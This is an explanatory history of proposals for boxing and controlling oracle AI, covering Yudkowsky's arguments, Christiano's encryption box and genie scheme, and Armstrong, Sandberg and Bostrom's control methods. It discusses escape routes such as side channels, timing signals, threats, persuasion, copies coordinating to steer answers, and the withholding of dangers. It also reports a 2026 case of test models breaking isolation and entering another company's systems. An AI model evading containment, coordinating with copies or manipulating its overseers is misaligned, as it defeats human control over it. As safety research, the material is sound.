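An oracle that knows human values without sharing them may also leave things out. Yudkowsky asked whether it would think about the consequences of its answers and warn people if they were about to lose something of value. A later commenter compared an oracle with a room of scientists, both receiving the same scientific questions on slips of paper, and asked why the oracle would be more dangerous if the answers were identical. Another replied that scientists do not want to destroy the world, so they would look out for a protein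 with a disastrous side effect. An indifferent oracle might, without lying, give the protein's design and not mention the danger, so the people checking its work would have to find it themselves.

One reader doubted that there was any room between a useless oracle and a Friendly AI. He wrote that a useful oracle has to get closer to the target than people can without reaching it, since an oracle that reached it would already be a Friendly AI. He compared this to designing a machine that finds a needle in a haystack, drops it and heads the other way. He also asked why an oracle that could solve these problems would not fix itself. The distinction between what an AI knows and what it cares about answers both points. An oracle can describe a Friendly AI without becoming one, and, by Bostrom's reasoning about the paperclip maximiser, an AI with a flawed goal has reason to keep that goal.

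### Which versions of the plan survive

If people could recognise a good design, they would not need an oracle that cares about them. The term "AI-complete" is modelled on "NP-complete", which comes from the study of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, even if no fast way to find them is known. Someone who asks for the factors of a large number can check the answer by multiplying them, whoever supplied it. In 2008 nobody had a comparable test for "an AI that always does the right thing", and writing one would require much of the theory that the oracle was supposed to provide.

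People also cannot run the code to see whether it is safe. In one commenter's example, people ask an oracle how to harvest grain more efficiently. It recommends a robot and supplies the software, and once they run it, the oracle is out of its box. He concluded that any answer that amounts to "run this code" carries this risk, while an oracle that cannot discuss code can answer questions about less and less of the world. Asking an oracle for the code of a Friendly AI carries the full risk.

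The simplest version of the plan is to ask the oracle Yudkowsky's question and run whatever it prints. This fails because people would already need to have solved most of the problem to trust or check the answer.

A commenter called Peter complained that Yudkowsky had not tried to evaluate the best possible oracle. He asked whether Bostrom imagined questions in English or in a language as precise as computer software, and whether Bostrom would restrict what people could ask. Peter could picture systems ranging from an ordinary tool for verifying software to the oracle that Yudkowsky attacked. Yudkowsky's claim explicitly concerns an English question about doing right, so it does not apply to the more modest of these systems.

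People could, for example, write down a theorem that a certain kind of AI keeps its goal when it rewrites itself, and ask the oracle for a proof. A small, well-understood program could check each step, regardless of the oracle's goals. Another reader mentioned interactive theorem provers such as Isabelle and Coq, which do this kind of checking, as part of the answer to how anyone could be sure a superintelligence was safe. An oracle could supply proofs without understanding what "should" means. But people would still have to state the right theorem, and a proof that an AI will keep its goal does not show that the goal is good.

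Questions of fact about people fall between these cases. For example, a team might ask how a thousand people would judge a proposed future after studying it for a year. The oracle would need to understand the people but would not have to decide what is right. The team could test the oracle's answers to smaller questions by running the study, but it would have to trust that the oracle was equally accurate and honest about larger ones.

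The LessWrong entry attributes to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute the broader position that any safe superintelligence would be FAI-complete. It applies this to tool AI and to Ben Goertzel's proposal for a "Nanny AI", a moderately superhuman system that would delay or prevent the arrival of anything more powerful. Yudkowsky's point about one English question does not support so broad a conclusion, because a system that only proves theorems might be safe and useful without being able to answer that question.

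### What a friendly oracle would add

Yudkowsky replied to Peter that the builders of the best possible oracle would have skipped none of the hard problems. They would have guaranteed that it stays stable as it improves itself and taught it what "should" means. It would check the distant effects of its answers and could refuse to give them. (Another reader had worried that someone might ask even a friendly oracle how to take over the world and get a workable plan.) He called this a Friendly Oracle AI and said that building it would save none of the theoretical work or the proofs. Each year he therefore asked himself how much safer an already Friendly AI would be if it were restricted to answering questions.

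The reader who first raised this had wondered whether the restriction would be like adding two bits of safety to a theory that already gave fifty. If each bit halves the chance of disaster, fifty bits leave a chance of about one in a million billion, and two more hardly matter. If the theory gives only three bits, the chance is one in eight, and two more bits reduce it to one in thirty-two. The restriction is therefore most valuable to builders whose theory is weak. Yudkowsky did not give a figure of his own.

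One commenter thought the only reason to build a friendly oracle was to ask it immediately to review the plans for a full Friendly AI. The oracle could correct mistakes in the design and point out features that the designers had not noticed. He thought a bug that would be catastrophic in a full Friendly AI might do less damage in an oracle, which could then tell people about it.

Asking an oracle to check plans for an AI is better than asking it for a design from scratch, because people would write the plans and could compare each correction with what they had intended. It works best for mistakes that matter only when an AI acts on a large scale, since an oracle might notice those without having caused any harm. It works badly if the builders have given the oracle and the planned AI the same wrong idea of what people value, because the oracle would judge the plans by that idea and approve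 them. People can often confirm a flaw that an oracle points out, but they have no similar way to confirm that a design it approves has no flaws left.

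## Christiano's two schemes of 2010

Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that people who could trust an oracle to design a Friendly AI would already have solved most of the problem. In December 2010 Paul Christiano tried to find a way to use an oracle without trusting it. At the time he described himself as a cryptographer rather than an AI researcher, though he later became well known for his work on alignment. His post *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) opens with a plan to develop an unfriendly AI that improves itself, put it in a box and ask it to make a friendly one. He assumed that the AI might be as hostile as its builders feared, and looked for protections that would still work.

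### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Christiano's example is an AI called Hal, which could design a Friendly AI in a couple of hours but would probably destroy the universe if someone simply ran it and asked for one. Even if no human reads Hal's output, the computer it runs on gives off heat and electromagnetic radiation. Builders can shield against the channels they think of, but a superintelligence might find one they missed. Christiano wanted a guarantee that would also cover the ones they missed.

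He found one in homomorphic encryption. In ordinary public-key encryption, anyone can use a published key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Homomorphic encryption also lets someone without the secret key do calculations on the encrypted data. The result is encrypted too, and when the holder of the secret key decrypts it, it matches what the same calculation would have given on the original data.

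The older RSA system can do this for multiplication. In its simplest form, a person encrypts a number by raising it to a public power *e* and keeping the remainder after division by a public number *N*. With the toy values *e* = 3 and *N* = 33, the number 2 becomes 8 and the number 4 becomes 31. A stranger who multiplies 8 by 31 and keeps the remainder gets 17. The holder of the secret key decrypts 17 to 8, which is 2 × 4, so the stranger has multiplied the two original numbers without knowing them. This works because *aᵉ* × *bᵉ* = (*ab*)*ᵉ*.

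A scheme that allows both multiplication and addition (with 1 + 1 = 0), as many times as needed, can run any program, because any calculation on bits can be built from these two operations but not from multiplication alone. Nobody knew whether such a "fully" homomorphic scheme could exist until Craig Gentry presented one in 2009. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *My long, complexity-theoretic journey* that it might or might not turn out to be the biggest cryptographic breakthrough in decades. The scheme's security depends on the assumption that a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is too hard for any feasible computer to solve.

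To run an AI this way, people encrypt its code as data and give it to an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the instructions of other programs. One reader objected that cryptographers had proved it impossible to encrypt a program and have someone else run it. Christiano replied that their proof concerned obfuscation, in which whoever runs the scrambled program can read its results. In his scheme the results stay encrypted too.

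The whole procedure has five steps:

1. People encrypt Hal, together with whatever information about the world it needs, and run it for a fixed time.
2. Hal writes the code of one proposed successor to an output channel, which is also encrypted.
3. People destroy Hal.
4. An automatic test, which Christiano called the arbiter, examines the successor while it is still encrypted. People decrypt only the verdict, which is a single bit.
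5. If the successor fails, they decrypt nothing else. If it passes, they run it in encrypted form and decrypt only the message that it sends.

### How strong the box would be

Christiano's argument for the box is a proof by contradiction. Suppose Hal could make something outside the computation, such as the machine's heat, depend on what it was thinking. An observer could then tell an encrypted Hal from an encrypted harmless program by measuring the heat. But if the encryption is secure, nobody without the secret key can feasibly tell apart two encrypted programs of the same length. Hal therefore cannot have a detectable effect on the world unless it breaks the encryption. Christiano wrote, "There is no opportunity for an AI to outthink me if I am right," but the cryptographer may have made a wrong assumption.

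Readers looked for ways around this. One suggested that Hal could send Morse code by pausing between long and short calculations. Christiano answered that a computation run this way cannot pause, since the outer machine carries out the same operations whatever the hidden data are. Another reader asked whether Hal could use the public key to encrypt random things until the encrypted text happened to look like a message. It couldn't, because a proper homomorphic scheme mixes fresh random numbers that Hal never sees into everything it encrypts.

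The secret key is a weaker point. The machine that does calculations with it may leak traces of it as radiation. Christiano proposed using a quantum computer for these calculations, or destroying the key and keeping a limited version that could decrypt only a legitimate output. He was confident that clever people could work out how to make such a limited key, but nobody had done so. Without one, someone who is merely curious can decrypt a successor that the arbiter rejected.

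The hardness of the lattice problem is also an assumption, and a superintelligence might be the first to find it false. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) shared a comment by the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought this was a good time for AI systems to be getting good at breaking codes. Green's reason was that their attacks would show which of the newer hard problems deserve confidence, unless AIs undermine all of them.

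Another objection is that Hal may be able to threaten its builder without communicating. One commenter imagined a builder who is confident that Hal can create humanlike minds inside the box and is willing to hurt them to get what it wants. The builder can work out the threat for himself, and may wish he had never switched Hal on. Christiano thought that running an AI in this way was no worse than its code existing, since people can imagine the same threat in either case. That would probably not reassure the builder, though he could avoid the problem by not thinking about what Hal might be doing.

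The encryption is also extremely slow, because a machine that cannot read the data cannot skip unneeded work as an ordinary program does. One reader pointed out that a program with 500 megabytes of memory might have to process every memory location each time it used one, which would make it some 500 million times slower. Christiano guessed that each operation of an ordinary processor would take about 300 homomorphic operations. His optimistic estimate for the cryptography of 2010 was a slowdown of a couple of billion times, although many processors could share the work. He hoped that people who took the problem seriously could reduce the slowdown to about a hundred times.

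*FHE can't save us*, a LessWrong post first published in 2024, estimates that homomorphic encryption requires between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as much computation as running a program normally. If Hal needs two hours on an ordinary machine, it would need 83 days at the lower figure and about 228 years at the higher one. At Christiano's figure of a couple of billion, it would need more than 400,000 years. This scheme supports containment, one of the four premises, better than any physical box could, but it largely sacrifices time to do so.

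### The test for friendliness

Even with a perfect box, the arbiter would still have to decide which successors are friendly. Christiano assumed, "optimistically" in his word, that researchers had already found a class of AIs whose friendliness a program could verify. Many readers told him this was probably incredibly difficult. He agreed in the comments: "The weak point of the scheme is the friendliness test, not the quarantine."

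Yudkowsky replied that the scheme is useful only if people can prove that a mind is Friendly even when a hostile superintelligence built it, can build such a superintelligence, and cannot build a Friendly AI directly. He thought this combination very improbable. The proofs he had in mind were supposed to preserve the programmers' good intentions while an AI rewrote itself a billion times, starting from something fairly stupid that reasonably trustworthy people had written. Proving that a finished AI from an enemy is Friendly would require considerably stronger methods.

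Another reader compared the scheme to a space suit for horses, which nobody ever built because by the time people could reach the moon they could also build electric rovers. Similarly, the reader said, people who understood friendliness and intelligence well enough to run Christiano's scheme could just build a Friendly AI. A third reader thought the comparison unfair, since Yudkowsky himself had argued for years that people might learn to build an AI long before they understood friendliness. That is a good reason to think people might have a hostile AI and no friendly one, but it doesn't explain how they would have the test.

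Christiano answered that he thought people were very unlikely to be able to build a friendly AI before they could build a hostile one. "I guess we can both be right concurrently," he wrote, "and then we are in trouble." He also thought that Yudkowsky underestimated how much it would help to have a superintelligence write the proof. Hal would send a proof along with the program, so the arbiter would only have to check the proof, not work out whether an arbitrary program was friendly.

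His case depends on solutions being easier to check than to find, which is usually true of mathematical proofs. A program can check a proof in time roughly proportional to its length *n*, but a blind search for an *n*-bit proof has to go through up to 2ⁿ strings, or about 10³⁰ for a proof of just 100 bits. One supporter of the scheme imagined researchers discovering a system of equations whose every solution encodes a Friendly AI. They might never be able to solve it, but they could easily check a solution that Hal found by plugging it in.

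Yudkowsky denied that verifying a proof of friendliness is easier than producing one. When readers pressed him, he said he had tried to write an explanation but gave up because it was too long. Readers could not judge his claim without it, but the equations example suggests how he could be right. Checking a proof is easy once somebody has written down exactly what it should prove, and the supporter himself said that finding the system of equations would be the difficult part. Christiano made nearly the same concession. He wrote that the real question was whether people had a formal language expressive enough to describe friendliness, and that getting that far might be as hard as the original problem.

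The definition would also have to be almost perfect. Christiano noted that even one false positive is dangerous when a superhuman mind is searching for the cases in which the test fails. Suppose a test wrongly passes only one in 10²⁴ of all programs a megabyte long. Ordinary programmers would probably never run into one. But there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs of that length, and since 10²⁴ is about 2⁸⁰, roughly 2⁷⁹⁹⁹⁹²⁰ of them would wrongly pass, and Hal needs to find only one that suits it.

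Christiano also argued that the test does not have to recognise every friendly program, only programs of some special form. He thought that anyone who can ever prove any AI friendly must have at least such a test. Another commenter described what it might look like under Yudkowsky's approach. The arbiter would accept a program if Hal showed how to derive it from a known friendly program through a series of changes, each of which preserves friendliness. This makes the test easier to imagine, but the people using it would have to start with a known friendly program. They would then already have a Friendly AI, perhaps a feeble one, and Hal could only help them improve it faster. This version of the test therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that his three conditions are unlikely to all hold at once.

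Christiano's expectation about proofs has held up better than his assumption about the test. AI systems now write mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI released many such proofs in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026). But nobody has yet written a formal statement of friendliness for such a system to prove.

One reader was more worried about the arbiter, and asked why a superintelligence could not corrupt it. Christiano answered that Hal can only give the arbiter a fixed-length string of bits, and that people destroy Hal before the arbiter reads it. If the arbiter is simple enough, people can prove beforehand how it will behave on any input. He advised never building an arbiter more powerful than people could verify. Another reader proposed using several arbiters. If two arbiters each have a 50 per cent chance of containing a flaw that Hal can exploit, and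 the flaws are independent, there is only a 25 per cent chance that Hal can fool both. The first reader doubted that anyone could know that two arbiters would be independent when faced with a superintelligence.

Christiano accepted that a complex incorruptible arbiter would be difficult to build, and suggested giving the boxed AI simpler tasks. For example, people could ask Hal for a short program that predicts some puzzling physical data, and have the arbiter report only whether Hal had found one. This is safer than asking for a Friendly AI because the arbiter needs no theory of human values, but the result would be much less valuable.

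### Asking for a textbook

One commenter thought that nobody would be able to check an AI's friendliness automatically in the foreseeable future. He proposed instead asking Hal for a textbook on the theory of Friendly AI, with exercises, that would teach a team of people enough to build one themselves. He also implied, sarcastically, that human psychology is not secure and that a superintelligence could fool several people at once.

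Christiano took the suggestion as mockery. He had designed the scheme to keep Hal from influencing anyone, even through the heat of its computer, so he called it "clearly absurd" to let a human read an entire book written by Hal. The commenter explained that he had meant to strengthen the method. He argued that a textbook was a feasible way to communicate the solution to a philosophical problem, and that people might make it safer by having each generation of researchers write a new textbook for the next, so that any delicate manipulation in the original would be lost. Christiano objected that a book that could take over its reader's mind could also make the reader write an equally destructive one for his successor.

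A third reader doubted that text and diagrams, read at the usual slow pace, could reliably take over anyone's mind. He suggested that volunteers could read the book first, and if it damaged them, the others would be dealing only with people of ordinary intelligence. This is a sensible precaution against a book that drives people mad or makes them obey, but it is less useful against one that contains a subtle mistake. Another commenter asked how confident he would be of noticing a gap in the argument if it were hidden behind "the best hand-waving ever written". He replied that he would not be confident at all, and that he would not trust such a textbook even from human experts whose motives he trusted. He saw the difficulty as choosing the axioms rather than proving the theorems.

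The textbook has an advantage over the arbiter, because people can study an argument for which nobody has written a formal test. They would learn why the design is supposed to work, and could compare the theory with what they already know. But the proposal gives up the protection that made Christiano's scheme attractive, since the oracle can again write at length to people who want to believe it. Someone else suggested a compromise, asking Hal only for solutions to subproblems that a machine can check, but another reader expected such subproblems to be rare.

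### Rebuilding an answer from yes and no

A machine-checkable problem can still be dangerous if it has more than one solution. Hal might know a thousand valid proofs of a theorem and choose the one whose wording hides a threat or harmful code. Hal also has no reason to cooperate in the first scheme, and may prefer to output nothing. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 20 December 2010) addresses both difficulties.

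Christiano described the AI as a genie in a bottle that hates its owner and wants to destroy civilisation. (Bostrom uses "genie" differently, for an AI that carries out commands.) The owner can destroy the genie or release it into another world, where it can do no harm. The genie cares more about being released than about anything else. The owner can also summon as many new genies as he likes. He asks each one for a proof with certain properties, and a filter shows him only whether it has supplied one. If it has, he releases it, and otherwise he destroys it. The filter always gives its result after exactly ten minutes, so the genie cannot send a signal by choosing when to answer.

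A single yes or no carries very little information, but people can combine many answers. Suppose that a problem has three solutions, written in bits as 011, 101 and 110. The owner asks one genie for a solution of length 1 and another for a solution of length 2, and both fail. A third genie finds one of length 3. The owner then asks for a solution that begins with 0, and a genie finds one. The next genie fails to find one that begins with 00, so the second bit must be 1. The next fails to find 010, so the answer is 011. The owner needed six genies to get three bits. None of them chose the answer, because the questions always lead to the shortest solution, and to the first in numerical order if several are equally short.

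The method takes 2*n* questions to extract an *n*-bit proof, *n* to find the length and *n* to find the bits. A proof a trillion bits long would take two trillion questions, or about 38 million years at ten minutes each.

Christiano said that a better method needs only about 80 questions. It finds the length by first asking whether a genie can supply a proof of at most half the maximum length, then repeatedly halving the remaining range in the same way. Finding the length takes about 40 questions, since log₂(10¹²) is about 40.

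The owner uses another 40 questions to reduce the number of acceptable proofs to one. He adds random requirements, each of which about half of all proofs meet. If there are *N* proofs, about *N*/2ᵏ meet *k* requirements. With a thousand proofs, about one is left after ten requirements. The owner does not know *N*, but he can find the right *k* by halving as well. He then lets one genie send a whole proof through the filter, which is safe because only one proof that the genie can think of will pass. Eighty questions at ten minutes each take a little over 13 hours.

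A genie cannot give a false yes, because the filter outputs yes only when it receives a valid proof. It can give a false no by withholding a proof, but then the owner destroys it. One reader noticed that a genie with an impossible task is destroyed whatever it does, and wondered whether such genies might refuse to work. Christiano replied that this would make no difference, since they cannot make the filter output yes anyway.

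None of this works unless the filter is perfect. One critic claimed that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes an unhackable filter impossible, but several others pointed out that he had confused finding proofs with checking them. Gödel showed that some statements have no proof within a given system, but a checker only has to verify the proofs it is given. Ordinary programming errors are a more realistic concern. The commenter jsteinhardt estimated that very good code has about one error per 10,000 lines, so a 500-line checker would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing one. Not every error would be exploitable, and people can reduce the risk by proving such a small program correct.

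The method also removes only the danger from the genie's choice. If almost every cure for cancer also wiped out humanity (Christiano's example), a cure picked without malice would probably do so too. To get a Friendly AI, the owner would still need a filter that recognises one. Christiano did not claim otherwise, but he strongly suspected that careful use of a genie would make friendliness "astronomically easier". He left the explanation for another time.

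### Why copies of an AI might cooperate

Yudkowsky objected that the genies might work together even if they could never communicate. He had been developing timeless decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were also choosing for everyone who reasons in the same way. Genies that reasoned this way could each predict that the others were in the same position, and all settle on the same plan.

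In the example with three solutions, suppose that 110 contains a harmful message. The genies that should supply solutions beginning with 0 and with 10 both withhold them. The remaining genies answer honestly, and the owner arrives at 110. He believes that nobody chose this answer, but the genies chose it together, sacrificing two of their number. The scheme therefore depends on whether any genie would accept destruction to help the others.

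Christiano argued that none would, because each genie cares most about its own release and nothing the others do later can make up for losing it. The commenter jimrandomh defended this reasoning, saying that a genie that ranks avoiding punishment strictly above destroying the world will answer honestly whatever the others do. But he doubted that a real AI would have exactly these preferences. It might expect that taking over the universe would let it undo its punishment in some unforeseen way. Another commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, thought the talk of genies saving themselves was misleading, because an AI only tries to get the best outcome by its own standards. He argued that if it values control of the world at all, its copies will coordinate to get it.

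To show that suitable preferences were possible, Christiano had described an AI that wants people to press a reward button before a punishment button. People would look at its answer, destroy the AI, and press whichever button it had earned. He recognised that such an AI might accept punishment if it expected a later AI to escape and have the reward button pressed many times, so it had to care only about which button was pressed first. He considered this goal far easier to specify than friendliness, and he was surely right. However, the AI would have to keep the goal while it made itself superintelligent, and several readers, including Yudkowsky, pointed out that this is a large part of the Friendly AI problem.

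A commenter called cousin_it suggested that a sufficiently clever AI might work out from its own code what sort of world it is in, including that people run many AIs in boxes, and let this influence what it does. Christiano responded to this kind of worry by adding an example to his post. The AI might suspect that it is only a simulation, and that someone will press the real reward button if and only if the simulated AI refrains from pressing its own. An AI whose only goal is the reward might then deliberately fail.

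About two years later Wei Dai, who had worked on decision theories related to Yudkowsky's, asked Christiano whether he still believed in the scheme. Dai suggested that each genie might commit itself to the common plan before looking for a proof, while it did not yet know whether it would be one of the losers. If two of 80 genies have to be destroyed, each has a 1 in 40 chance of being destroyed. Joining the plan is then worthwhile for a genie if success would benefit it more than a fortieth as much as destruction would harm it. A genie with jimrandomh's strict ranking would still refuse, because it would not accept even a small chance of punishment in return for control of the world.

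Christiano replied that he had learned much since writing the post, and that "This scheme doesn't work." He had already added a note comparing his argument to what he considered a well-known mistake about Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers a person two boxes. One contains a thousand dollars. The other contains a million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both always seems to bring an extra thousand dollars. Yet people who take both usually leave with only a thousand, while those who take one usually leave with a million. Christiano thought that a rational agent would take one box, so he could not also argue that a genie should answer honestly because honesty is better for it whatever the other genies do.

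The scheme was supposed to be safe with an AI far cleverer than its owner, and that required a proof that the AI would not cheat. The objections do not prove that an AI with carefully chosen preferences would cheat, but Christiano admitted that nobody knew how to prove any statement of the form "a rational agent will do X", and that the claim his scheme needed was one of the simplest such statements he could think of. In a second edit to the post, he withdrew the scheme completely and referred readers to Dai and cousin_it.

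Christiano had never recommended that anyone use the scheme. His original post carried what he called an extremely important disclaimer: "I do not think AI boxing is a good idea." He kept thinking about boxes because an unfriendly AI might become possible before people could build a Friendly one, and because rigorous work on the problem could teach them how to design fundamentally safe AIs. He doubted that even a good quarantine would last long once the AI was doing productive work for society. He wrote that people would almost certainly let it out without it ever having said anything. He thought the only real hope was to use the AI to solve Friendly AI before its existence was widely known.

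Christiano had a higher opinion of the first scheme than of the second, and told Dai that the article on encryption had held up surprisingly well. In a much later comment, he still considered its cryptography sound but no longer endorsed the idea or found it interesting.

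## Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 analysis

In their 2012 article *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom went through ways people might control an oracle and judged how much each would help. This was a more modest task than that of Christiano, who had looked for a scheme he could prove safe and withdrew it when he could not. Armstrong covered the same ground in a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which ends with a somewhat firmer recommendation.

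Armstrong thought it very hard to predict which approach to building a general AI would succeed. He therefore looked for methods that might suit many designs, and accepted that some would be impossible for the design people ended up with. He also expected a project to use several methods at once, so an imperfect method could still be worth having.

### What to ask for

Ideally, the oracle would give a friendly AI design simple enough for people to check, though interim results would also help.

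Christiano's critics had pointed out that a reliable check of that kind would be very hard to write. Without one, the oracle would have to judge what people would accept as a check. An oracle that understands people well could then send them a design that is convincing but hard to verify, and they might not notice that they had accepted it without verifying it.

The best questions for an oracle are narrow, with answers that people can check and that lead to actions they can reverse. Which of two bridge designs would survive a storm is a good example, since engineers can test the calculation and take down a bridge that performs badly.

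A request for a friendly AI does much worse. It is about as broad as a question can be, because the design has to settle how a superintelligence will behave in situations that nobody has foreseen. People could study the design for years without committing to anything, but they may be unable to reverse the decision to switch the agent on, because an agent with a flawed goal has a reason to stop them from correcting it. Safety therefore depends almost entirely on finding any serious flaw beforehand.

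Interim results fit the criteria better. Armstrong thought, for example, that a few good ideas might suffice to define space and time rigorously enough for programmers to use the definitions in an AI's rules. If an oracle supplied such a definition, people could study it, test it in small programs and drop it if it failed. They would still have to design the friendly AI themselves, but they would have better definitions to work with.

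In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reported that AI systems had found training methods that reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. On seven of the ten, the best methods beat the proposals of experienced human researchers, who had no chance to revise them. The AI systems could search the web, write code and train models, so their success is evidence that AI can produce useful interim results, but not that an AI restricted to answering questions can.

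### Limiting what the oracle can do

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom sorted methods of controlling an oracle into three groups. Capability control limits what the oracle can do or what information it has. Motivational control shapes its goals. The third group, which they called checks and balances, aims to detect misbehavior early enough to shut the oracle down.

Physical confinement is the most obvious form of capability control. Besides the metal cage and the bunker, Armstrong suggested surrounding the machine with explosives that a willing gatekeeper could set off. He trusted crude precautions more than clever ones, reasoning that an oracle might conceivably defeat a very advanced electronic lock, but a machine without limbs cannot knock down a wall. He saw no real limit to how many such measures a cautious project could add, and thought people already understood their effects well.

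Developers have since had trouble confining AI systems. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into another company's systems, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those models were agents in software enclosures with some connection to other machines, whereas Armstrong's box is connected only through its text channel. A sealed box may still be easy to build, but developers have strong reasons to give an AI the connections that make it useful, and Armstrong's confidence in physical measures does not apply to a box with those connections.

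Armstrong wanted every project to use physical limits, but he did not think they would make an oracle safe, because people would still have to talk to it. He cited Yudkowsky's AI-box games as a sign of how much an AI might achieve by talking.

A project can respond by limiting what the oracle may say. Besides the three replies "yes", "no" and "undetermined", Armstrong considered letting the oracle give the first three significant figures of a probability. There are 900 combinations of three significant figures, so one answer can carry log₂ 900 bits, or nearly ten, about as much as six of the three-way answers. This gives the oracle more room to hide a message, but people also learn more from each answer and need fewer follow-up questions, each of which would give the oracle another chance to pass on a message. Armstrong mentioned both effects without saying which was larger.

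The limit also does not control the content of the answers. An oracle that can only say "yes" or "no" can still steer human development if people act on its answers. If a project asks ten thousand yes-or-no questions about the design of an AI and follows the answers, the oracle has made thousands of design decisions. Armstrong considered restricting output very useful, but mainly because it slows down attempts at persuasion.

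The project can also reset the oracle after each question, restoring it to a saved state so that it doesn't remember the question. This prevents some long-term plans, such as giving a harmless answer this week to set up a harmful one next month. Armstrong rated resetting above running the oracle inside simulated worlds, and rated restricting the information the oracle receives lowest of all. The earlier argument about Christiano's genies suggests that resetting has limits, because an oracle that expects its later copies to reason as it does might coordinate with them without remembering anything.

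Resetting is also awkward for the plan to use an oracle to design a friendly AI. The design would presumably take a long series of questions, each building on earlier answers. If the oracle forgets those answers, people have to give them back to it, which restores part of the memory they erased. Resetting suits an oracle that answers unrelated questions much better than one that works on a single large project.

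### Shaping what the oracle wants

Armstrong thought that people probably already knew how to do capability control. He saw the most room for progress in motivational control, which he described as a kind of ethics in reverse. People know roughly how they want the oracle to behave: it should stay in its box, answer truthfully and not plot against them. They have to find motives that would make it behave that way, and make sure it has them.

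Armstrong thought it much easier to train an AI to be safe than to write a utility function that would make it safe, but much harder to find out what a trained AI has learned than to check that an AI is following a given utility function. Explicit rules lie somewhere in between.

#### Rules

Rules are the most intuitive approach, and Armstrong thought they might be the most secure if people could define their terms clearly. Even the terms in "stay in the box" are difficult to define. The programmers' definition of "the oracle" should presumably cover exact copies of its code, slightly changed copies, different programs that behave in the same way, and collections of smaller programs that do so when run together. "The box" is easier to define than "staying in", which has to allow the computer's waste heat to leave the box but forbid a laser beam that it builds to blast the outside world.

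Time needs a definition too. Armstrong gave an example, which he admitted was trivial, of an oracle that accepts that painlessly killing a person who will die in a microsecond anyway is no crime if it achieves some other good. This premise sounds almost harmless, but the oracle would become extremely dangerous if it could redefine a thousand years as a microsecond. People have little experience with beings that can change their own clocks, so they have never had to spell out how many of their rules assume that clocks can't be changed this way.

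The oracle might also improve on the physics that people used to write its rules. If it discovers a theory in which there are no electrons, it could conclude that a rule about electrons no longer restricts it. Yudkowsky had objected in 2008 that physics contains no basic objects called "programmer" or "question". Armstrong's example suggests that even a rule written only in terms from physics may be insecure, since those terms can change too.

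He was nevertheless fairly hopeful about this part. He thought that once the oracle understood space and time correctly, people could more easily add rules requiring it to answer within a certain period or use only certain resources. They would still need to define those resources separately.

#### Training by feedback

The alternative to defining a concept is to teach it. In reinforcement learning, people reward an AI when it behaves well, and it adjusts itself to earn more reward. It can learn what time is from the ticking of a clock, and what a boundary is by moving around in a body. Armstrong saw two large advantages in this method: it depends less on exact definitions, and an AI that has understood a restriction as people intended will follow its spirit as well as its letter.

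The drawback is that people cannot tell whether the AI has understood it that way. They may have the complete code and still not know what it means. Armstrong was especially worried about the end of training, when the AI changes from pupil to oracle and may start to interpret the concepts it learned differently. He also expected trouble with complex questions whose terms people do not clearly understand themselves.

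Feedback also teaches the oracle about its trainers. As it learns which answers make reward more likely, it has reason to build a detailed model of the trainers and what pleases them, which gives it practice in persuasion. The oracle may become better at telling the truth, at telling people what they want to hear, or at both, and the trainers will have trouble knowing which unless they already know the right answers.

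Armstrong thought it very possible that an AI capable of improving itself would learn mainly from human feedback, so he wanted people to study such methods. This was a good guess about where the field was going, since companies now train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers.

#### Utility functions

A utility function that provably kept an oracle from harming people would be the most complete solution. Armstrong wrote that finding one would be very hard, and not much simpler than finding one for an AI that acts. He recommended using parts of this approach as extra precautions.

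One such piece is a high discount rate, which makes the oracle care much less about later results than about earlier ones. If a result loses half its value to the oracle with every hour of delay, a plan that succeeds in a day would have to be worth 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) times as much as a good answer now before the oracle would prefer it. This works if the designers limit how much any result can be worth, since a sufficiently valuable result could otherwise outweigh the delay.

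In a LessWrong discussion of related ideas, Christiano described an oracle that cares only about the next hour. After 30 minutes, people would destroy everything in the box except a small store holding the answer. They would read it only after the hour ended, so the oracle would have no stake in their reaction. Yudkowsky asked whether this was more than giving the AI a short horizon, restricting its output and blowing up the computer. Christiano himself was very doubtful that anyone could prevent such an AI from choosing its answer maliciously, or could define "the inside of the box" for it. Another reader replied that an AI which really cared only about answering correctly within the hour would have no reason to be malicious. That is true, but it assumes that its builders have given it exactly that goal.

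Armstrong contributed a technique called utility indifference, which he had set out in a 2010 technical report. It changes an AI's utility function so that the AI does not care whether a particular chance event happens. It could make an oracle indifferent to the explosives around it, so that the oracle would have no reason to disarm them. Armstrong was more interested in using the technique to make the oracle indifferent to the effect of its answers on people.

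The idea is easiest to follow with an oracle that does not care whether anyone reads its answer. Let *R* be the event that somebody reads it and *N* the event that nobody does. For each possible answer *a*, the designers add a correction to the oracle's utility whenever *R* happens:

C(*a*) = E[U | *N*, *a*] − E[U | *R*, *a*].

Here E[U | *N*, *a*] is the utility that the oracle expects if it gives answer *a* and nobody reads it, and E[U | *R*, *a*] is the utility it expects if somebody does. With the correction, the two cases are worth the same to the oracle, so its total for each answer is E[U | *N*, *a*], and it chooses an answer as though nobody will read it.

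Suppose a manipulative answer is worth 10 to the oracle if people read it and 1 if they don't, while an honest answer is worth 4 if they read it and 3 if they don't. If there is a 90 per cent chance that people will read the answer, an ordinary oracle values the manipulative one at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 and the honest one at 3.9, so it manipulates them. The indifferent oracle compares only the values if nobody reads the answer, 1 and 3, so it answers honestly.

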